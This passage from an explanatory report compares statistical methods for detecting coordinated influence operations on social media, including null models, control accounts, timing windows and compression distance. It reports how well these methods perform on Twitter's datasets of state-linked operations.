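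Very short windows hide even more coordination. If ten fake accounts post the same link within one minute and nobody else posts in that minute, swapping links within a one-minute window changes nothing, so the p-value is 1. A window of several hours would account for time zones without preserving that burst in the null model.

### Comparison accounts

An analyst can observe innocent accounts instead of simulating them. In the Welsh example, the analyst would draw pairs of other Welsh speakers with similar activity and count how many overlap as much as the suspects do. About 29 in 1,000 pairs would have five posts in common. This comparison automatically accounts for language, feeds, time of day and anything else the controls share with the suspects. Its precision is limited because 180 ordinary Welsh speakers make only 16,110 pairs, far too few to support a p-value of one in a billion. If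 all the Welsh speakers are fake, the analyst has no suitable controls.

*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) showed how much controls can change a conclusion. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had examined interactions between accounts from different states' information operations and reported strategic cooperation among thirteen states. The 2025 paper examined 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. It had 3,918 operation accounts and 80,108 controls for Russia, and 11 operation accounts and 929 controls for Bangladesh.

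They looked at retweets and replies between states, and at five kinds of similarity: the same retweets, links or hashtags, similar texts, and retweets within ten seconds of the original post. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

(engagements with the other state / the account's total engagements) × (engagements with the other state / the other state's posts)

An account that made five of its ten retweets from a campaign with 50 posts scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A busy account that made five of its 1,000 retweets from a campaign with 10,000 posts scores 0.005 × 0.0005 = 0.0000025. The score thus adjusts for the account's activity and the campaign's volume, much as a degree-preserving model does.

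Without controls, the operations of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed connected to Qatar's, Iran's to Cuba's, and Russia's, China's and Iran's to one another. Pantè and colleagues compared the scores of operation accounts and controls using a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be larger than in the other. Across 197 tests, no pair of states showed a significant difference between operation accounts and controls. For the link between Qatar's operations and those of Egypt and the Emirates, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value listed in the paper is 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

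This removes most of the support for the earlier claim, because controls with no known connection to any operation behaved much the same way. The similarity doesn't prove that no states cooperated. The Mann-Whitney test compares whole groups and can miss a few cooperating accounts. If 40 of the roughly 3,900 accounts from Egypt, the Emirates and Qatar outscored every control and the rest looked like controls, the test statistic would shift by only about one standard deviation, ignoring ties. Pantè and colleagues also caution that choosing controls by hashtag, as they did, can make the comparison too broad or too narrow.

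### What timing adds

Fans with the same taste share the same links, but seldom within seconds of each other. Suppose two fans share the same 20 links, and each fan independently shares each link at a random moment in the 12 hours after it appears. The probability that they share a given link within 25 seconds of each other is about 0.001, and the probability that they do so for five or more of the 20 is about 3 in 100 billion. Repeated near-simultaneous sharing is therefore strong evidence of automation or common control, even between accounts with identical interests.

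The advantage shrinks when news breaks. If both fans share every link within ten minutes of its appearance, the probability of five or more close matches is about 0.02. One fix is to keep each link's actual share times and randomly reassign them among the accounts that shared it. This preserves the burst and every overlap, so it tests only the synchrony. It fails when only fake accounts shared a link, because the shuffle then just swaps times among them.

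*Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) considers both how fast and how often pages share links, because an operator can easily change the timing of posts. The study covered 11.2 million link posts from the 16,169 most popular English-language pages that had mentioned at least one of eight leading US politicians. These pages produced more than 91% of user engagement in that category. The method is designed to detect highly regular statistical patterns in both measures, and researchers can recalibrate it for other platforms and periods.

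An earlier proposal shows how a test of speed can work in detail. Broniatowski (2021), in *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, measured the gaps between successive shares of the same link. Across several searches the gaps clustered around averages of about 14 and 40 seconds, and he treated the faster cluster as coordinated. With a Poisson distribution for each cluster, the log-odds that a gap of x seconds belongs to the faster one are

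25.8 − 1.04x

The log-odds are positive when the gap, x, is below 25 seconds. For every pair of pages or groups, he tested whether the average log-odds were above zero, correcting for multiple tests. Because the log-odds are linear in x, this is the same as testing whether the pair's average gap is under 25 seconds.

The method doesn't account for a link's popularity. If 1,000 unconnected pages share a story within an hour, successive shares are 3.6 seconds apart on average. Its most connected results were still far from random, and included sets of apparently local news pages, such as The Manchester Times and The Jackson Times, and several pages devoted to pimple-popping videos. The similar names suggest common ownership, which shared interest wouldn't explain. But a publisher that posts one story to all its pages isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

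Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, found that techniques designed to expose influence operations mostly detected media groups sharing their stories, activists sharing memes, and advertising networks promoting gambling and scams.

The time window also matters. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* reports that one earlier project used a one-second window to find bot networks and a one-minute window to find coordinated accounts in general. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* used ten minutes to look for grassroots coordination, because people need time to see each other's tweets. A ten-minute window will therefore pick up activists responding to one another. On TikTok, Luceri and colleagues found accounts that promoted the same web page and posted within five-minute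 intervals. They treated this as supporting evidence, as they did signs such as auto-generated usernames in another group.

Tests based on timing can miss real operations. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared how quickly accounts in known campaigns shared the same links. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns labelled 2019 showed little or no coordination at short timescales compared with the baseline. Later campaigns from both countries did show such coordination, at levels similar to a Russian campaign labelled 2018, so a timing test would have detected the Chinese and Iranian operations only after the operators changed their habits.

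## How well do these tests find known operations?

These tests find some operations almost perfectly and do worse than guessing on others. The most direct evaluation appears to be by Silva and colleagues, who ranked accounts from nine operations that Twitter had attributed to states, mixed with other accounts. The ranking separated the Venezuelan and Cuban operations from the other accounts almost completely, but it rated most of one Iranian operation's accounts as less suspicious than the accounts around them. Half of the operations' accounts posted too little to be scored, and the study doesn't show whether the null model works better than a plain similarity cut-off.

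### Accounts that Twitter attributed to states

Twitter, now X, began publishing accounts from state-linked operations in October 2018. *Disclosing state-linked information operations we've removed* reports that the company had since released 37 datasets covering 17 countries and more than 200 million posts. These datasets contain only the operations' own accounts, so an evaluation also needs accounts outside the operations to measure how often a test wrongly flags them.

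Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, collected such control accounts for 26 of the campaigns. For every hashtag a campaign used, they searched Twitter for other accounts that had used it on the same day. For example, if an operation's account posted #election on 10 September 2019, any other account that did so that day could become a control. They then downloaded up to 100 of each control's posts from the matching dates, collecting more than 13 million posts by 303,000 control accounts.

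The controls match the operations only loosely. In the median campaign, the controls used 31% of the operation's hashtags and posted on 44% of its active dates. For one Iranian campaign, they used only 3% of the hashtags.

The labels also show only that Twitter attributed an account to a campaign, not which other accounts it worked with or which of its posts belonged to the campaign. Some operations used hijacked accounts, whose records can include years of posts by the original owner. Researchers can therefore check whether a method ranks operation accounts above controls, but not whether two linked accounts actually worked together.

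The controls are even less certain. Seckin and colleagues warn that a search for a hashtag like #crypto may also collect spam accounts run by one person. The evaluation would then count correct detections of those accounts as false positives.

### From 152,000 accounts to 10,000

Silva and colleagues compared accounts by the posts they retweeted, the hashtags they used and the links they shared. For each indicator, they dropped accounts with fewer than ten relevant posts, then items that fewer than ten accounts had used, and then accounts with fewer than ten different items left. An account stayed in the test if it passed these filters for at least one indicator. A campaign stayed if at least 50 operation accounts and 50 controls remained, which ruled out 17 of the 26 campaigns, so the evaluation provides no evidence about operations with a dozen or so accounts.

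In the nine remaining campaigns, filtering kept about half of the operation accounts (4,937 of 9,822) but only 3.5% of the controls (5,035 of 141,980), probably because the dataset has so few posts from each control. In one Chinese dataset, only 124 of 699 operation accounts remained, so even a perfect ranking of the remaining accounts would find less than a fifth of that operation.

These losses depend on the filter. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) used a more lenient one on the same data. It required ten posts per account and kept any post with an item that at least two accounts had used and that appeared at least ten times in total. In the Chinese dataset, 587 operation accounts and 28,448 controls passed this filter.

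### From pairs to accounts

Each pair of accounts has up to three p-values, one per indicator, but the labels apply to single accounts, so Silva and colleagues combined the p-values twice.

The p-values for each pair of accounts were first combined, either by keeping the smallest or by multiplying them. If a pair has p-values of 0.04 for retweets, 0.05 for hashtags and 0.03 for links, the smallest is 0.03 and the product is 0.00006. Multiplying combines the evidence from several weak signals that point the same way. If the pair has nothing in common on an indicator, the p-value for that indicator is 1 and the product doesn't change.

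They then combined the pair values for each account, in four ways:

- keep the smallest value among all its partners, meaning the accounts with which it shares at least one item
- multiply the values of all its partners
- count the partners with a value of 0.05 or less
- calculate its eigenvector centrality in the network of those partners, which is higher when an account's partners are themselves well connected

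Two ways of combining indicators and four ways of combining partners make eight variants.

### Results for each operation

The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. Below 0.5, controls tend to rank as more suspicious than operation accounts.

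Multiplying at both steps gave the highest average, about 0.75. Counting partners did almost as well, at 0.74, and keeping the smallest p-value at both steps did worst, at 0.63.

| Dataset | Operation accounts tested | Controls tested | AUC, multiplying at both steps | AUC, all eight variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 475 of 578 | 104 of 6,327 | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Cuba | 428 of 503 | 1,505 of 30,099 | 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.98 |
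| Ecuador | 227 of 786 | 358 of 21,137 | 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.93 |
| UAE | 2,822 of 3,658 | 450 of 10,545 | 0.88 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Iran 3 | 173 of 210 | 113 of 2,240 | 0.76 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| China 1 | 124 of 699 | 1,106 of 42,120 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.68 |
| Iran 4 | 227 of 2,519 | 283 of 7,612 | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Iran 1 | 313 of 660 | 416 of 5,015 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 148 of 209 | 700 of 16,885 | 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.56 |

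Results depend far more on the operation than on the test variant. For Iran 6, the operation account looked more suspicious in only about 35,000 of the 103,600 possible pairs of one operation account and one control, an AUC of 0.34. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.66, but only someone who already had the labels would know to reverse it.

Silva and colleagues don't explain the Iran 6 result. The lowest score, 0.22, came from eigenvector centrality, which fits the idea that many of the 700 controls were strongly linked to each other. These linked accounts could be a fan community, or spam accounts like those in the #crypto example.

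### Activity could explain some of the success

These datasets include the full posting history of each operation account but only a small sample of each control's posts. The Cuban dataset has about 9,500 posts per operation account and 45 per control, so even ranking accounts by number of posts might separate the two groups well. The null model adjusts each pair's p-value for activity, but multiplying an account's p-values across its partners can make the result depend on activity again, because the product of many unremarkable p-values is still tiny. A busy account with 1,000 partners and a p-value of 0.9 with each would rank as more suspicious than a quiet one with ten partners and a p-value of 0.001 with each.

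Counting only the partners with p-values at or below 0.05 leaves out all the values of 0.9, and it scored nearly as well. The number of partners is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But an account with more partners has more chances of a low p-value, so this variant doesn't fully remove the effect of partner numbers. Filtering out the quietest controls narrows the gap in activity, though the study doesn't report by how much.

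Silva and colleagues compare their eight variants only with one another and leave other methods to future work. Their study shows that a ranking built on a null model can work, but not that the null model is the reason. Two simple baselines would largely settle that question, one ranking the same accounts by number of posts and the other by their highest cosine similarity with no null model.

### Too few small p-values

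As reported earlier, fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 linked pairs in the Cuban hashtag data had a p-value below 0.01. This suggests that the null model describes real sharing poorly, not that the test rarely raises false alarms.

If every account picked hashtags as the null model assumes, about 1% of all pairs would have a p-value below 0.01. The 800,000 pairs include only those that share at least one hashtag, and pairs that share none have a p-value of 1. If half of all pairs shared a hashtag, about 2% of those should fall below 0.01. The data also contains the operation itself, which should raise the percentage further.

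A likely reason is that real people stick to their own subjects, whereas the null model gives all busy accounts nearly the same mix of hashtags. Two people with different interests therefore look less alike than the model predicts, which would explain why the busy Cuban pair had a p-value above 0.9.

The model overestimates chance similarity for most pairs, which come from different communities, and underestimates it for pairs within one community, such as the Welsh speakers. Even when few p-values are small overall, false alarms can be common within one community, so a cut-off of 0.01 doesn't guarantee one false alarm in a hundred for any particular group. An analyst can check this by plotting a histogram of the p-values for pairs of controls in each community, which should be roughly flat if the model fits.

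### Adding time

A different approach, tested on all 26 datasets, is that of Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. They give each pair of accounts a weight that depends on how soon one account repeats the other's action:

weight = sum of e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of accounts that used an item, and Δt is the time between one account's use of it and the other's next use. The sum runs over all shared items and all such gaps. The number β sets how fast the weight falls as Δt grows. With β at 0.1 per minute, two accounts that post the same link five minutes apart get a weight of 0.06 if 11 accounts posted it and 0.0006 if 1,001 did. With 11 accounts and a gap of an hour, the weight is 0.00025.

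The method builds separate networks for retweets, hashtags, mentions and links, then looks for clusters across all four. For each network, it uses the β that divides the accounts most sharply into groups, so it needs no labelled data.

Iannucci and colleagues compared it with 15 versions of earlier methods and with each of its own four networks used alone. It had the best average rank, 3.12 out of 20, on a measure they call weighted precision. A much simpler method, which links accounts that mention the same person within five minutes, was close behind at 3.38 and ranked first across all six measures. A method based on how many retweets accounts had in common came last in both rankings. The choice of what to compare seems to matter at least as much as how sophisticated the model is.

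| Dataset | Precision of the best cluster | Share of the operation in that cluster | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 0.98 | 41% | 0.97 |
| China 1 | 0.98 | 6% | 0.92 |
| UAE | 1.00 | 3% | 1.00 |
| Iran 4 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.99 |
| Iran 6 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.99 |

For each operation account in a cluster of two or more, weighted precision takes the fraction of the cluster that belongs to the operation, then averages these fractions. Iannucci and colleagues intended it to penalise methods that leave most accounts on their own. But the calculation excludes those accounts, so a method that found one correct pair and nothing else would score 1. One of the earlier methods scored 1.00 for the UAE operation, although its best cluster held less than half a percent of the operation's accounts. High values in the last column therefore indicate pure clusters, which may contain little of the operation.

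Iran 6, which Silva and colleagues' method ranked below its controls, formed almost pure clusters here. Its accounts may have coordinated their timing or whom they mentioned, and Silva and colleagues use neither signal. The two studies also tested different sets of accounts, so the filters could explain part of the difference.

The method doesn't test whether a cluster could arise by chance. Its clustering step puts every account in some group, however weak the links, and Iannucci and colleagues list such a test as future work. Both studies start from the same datasets, but neither includes the other's method.

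Pote and colleagues added another kind of evidence, the app each account posted from, to an existing detection method and got a modest but consistent improvement. Some of the apps look like rented infrastructure. One family of 48 apps, all named "erased" plus a number, was used by accounts in campaigns from 12 countries. X no longer provides this information, so researchers can't use it to detect new operations.

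### The soft-degree model and bots

Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) had earlier used a version of the soft-degree model to study automated accounts in *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*. They collected about 1.1 million Italian tweets on migration from one month in early 2019, and linked an author to a retweeter only if the retweeting exceeded what the activity of both accounts and the popularity of the tweets would produce. This reduced 127,275 accounts to 14,883. Among the remaining accounts, 22 human users, including nine of the ten most influential, had 22 bots in common among their retweeters. Caldarelli and colleagues called such groups "bot squads" and believed they were the first to report them.

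That study can't show how well the model detects operations, because a classifier labeled the bots and Twitter had not attributed the accounts to anyone. The classifier was right on more than 95% of its training data. If it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine accounts, nearly 6,000 of the 9,396 accounts it labeled as bots would be human. Several politicians can also have the same automated supporters without having arranged it.

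### The soft-degree model on Twitter's lists

De Clerck and colleagues used Twitter's lists. They linked accounts by hashtags, tested each link against the soft-degree model at a 5% false discovery rate, and treated every account that still had a link as a suspect. They scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classification, 0 for one no better than chance and −1 for one that is always wrong.

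| Operation | Operation's share of the largest connected group, before the test | After the test | Operation accounts still in that group | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 20% | 78% | 84% | 0.63 |
| Indonesia | 2% | 96% | 33% | 0.66 |
| Cuba | 1% | 10% | 88% | 0.26 |
| China | 93% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.03 |

For Honduras, the test cut 4.2 million links to 256,000 and kept most of the operation. For China, it lost nearly everything. The operation made up 93% of the accounts there, so by the f² rule described earlier, about 86% of its overlap would be expected by chance under the null model. This is consistent with the loss, though De Clerck and colleagues don't propose it as the explanation.

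They also tested who retweeted whom, where the coefficients were much higher, up to 0.97 for Serbia. Those figures measure something different, since this test looks for unusually frequent reteweeting of one account by another, not overlap between two accounts. It also had trouble with very active accounts. In a dataset from Qatar, one account had interacted with more than 80% of all the messages. Its links were not unusual under the model, so many operation accounts connected only through it dropped out.

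The study has no matched controls. Its other accounts belong to people whose posts the operation retweeted or replied to, and the data contains only those posts. An ordinary account with two or three recorded posts has little chance of a significant link, so false alarms are rarer than they would be on the platform itself.

### Compression

Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, measure similarity with an ordinary file compressor, gzip. They write out the identifiers of everything an account retweeted, in order, as one long string. A compressor saves space by finding repetition, so two similar strings take up little more room together than one does alone. If C is the compressed size, the distance between strings x and y is

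(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two strings compress to 1,000 bytes each and 1,100 bytes together, their distance is 0.1. If they have nothing in common, they compress to about 2,000 bytes together and their distance is about 1.

Loru and colleagues tested this on the Honduran operation, using the 2,100 accounts in the top 1% by number of retweets. Flagging any account within a distance of 0.3 of another gave an F1 score of 0.87. They chose 0.3 because it scored best on the labelled data. An investigator of a new operation couldn't choose the cut-off this way, but any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.6 scored above 0.82. An earlier method had reached 0.91 on the same operation. A classifier reached 0.968, but it was trained on labelled accounts from the same operation it was tested on.

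The method has no null model, so it doesn't estimate how short the distance between two busy accounts would be by chance if both retweet the same popular posts. One operation is also too few to judge the method by, given how much results vary in the other studies.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Study | Operations | Other accounts in the test | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 9 | Matched by hashtag and date, then strictly filtered | AUC | 0.34 to 1.00 |
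| Iannucci and colleagues | 26 | Matched by hashtag and date | F1 of the best cluster | 0.02 to 0.71 |
| De Clerck and colleagues, hashtags | 16 | People the operation retweeted or replied to | Matthews coefficient | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Loru and colleagues | 1 | Heavy retweeters on the same topics | F1 | 0.87 |

Compression's 0.87 for Honduras and the soft-degree model's 0.63 for an operation from the same country are different measures computed on different accounts, so they don't show that compression works better.

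As with the AI detectors, the share of accounts that belong to an operation can greatly change a test's score. Suppose a test flags 80% of operation accounts and 5% of all others. If half the accounts belong to the operation, as in Silva and colleagues' filtered data, 94% of the flags are correct and F1 is 0.86. If 5% belong to it, 46% of the flags are correct and F1 is 0.58. On a platform where one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct and F1 is 0.03. The AUC would be the same in all three cases.
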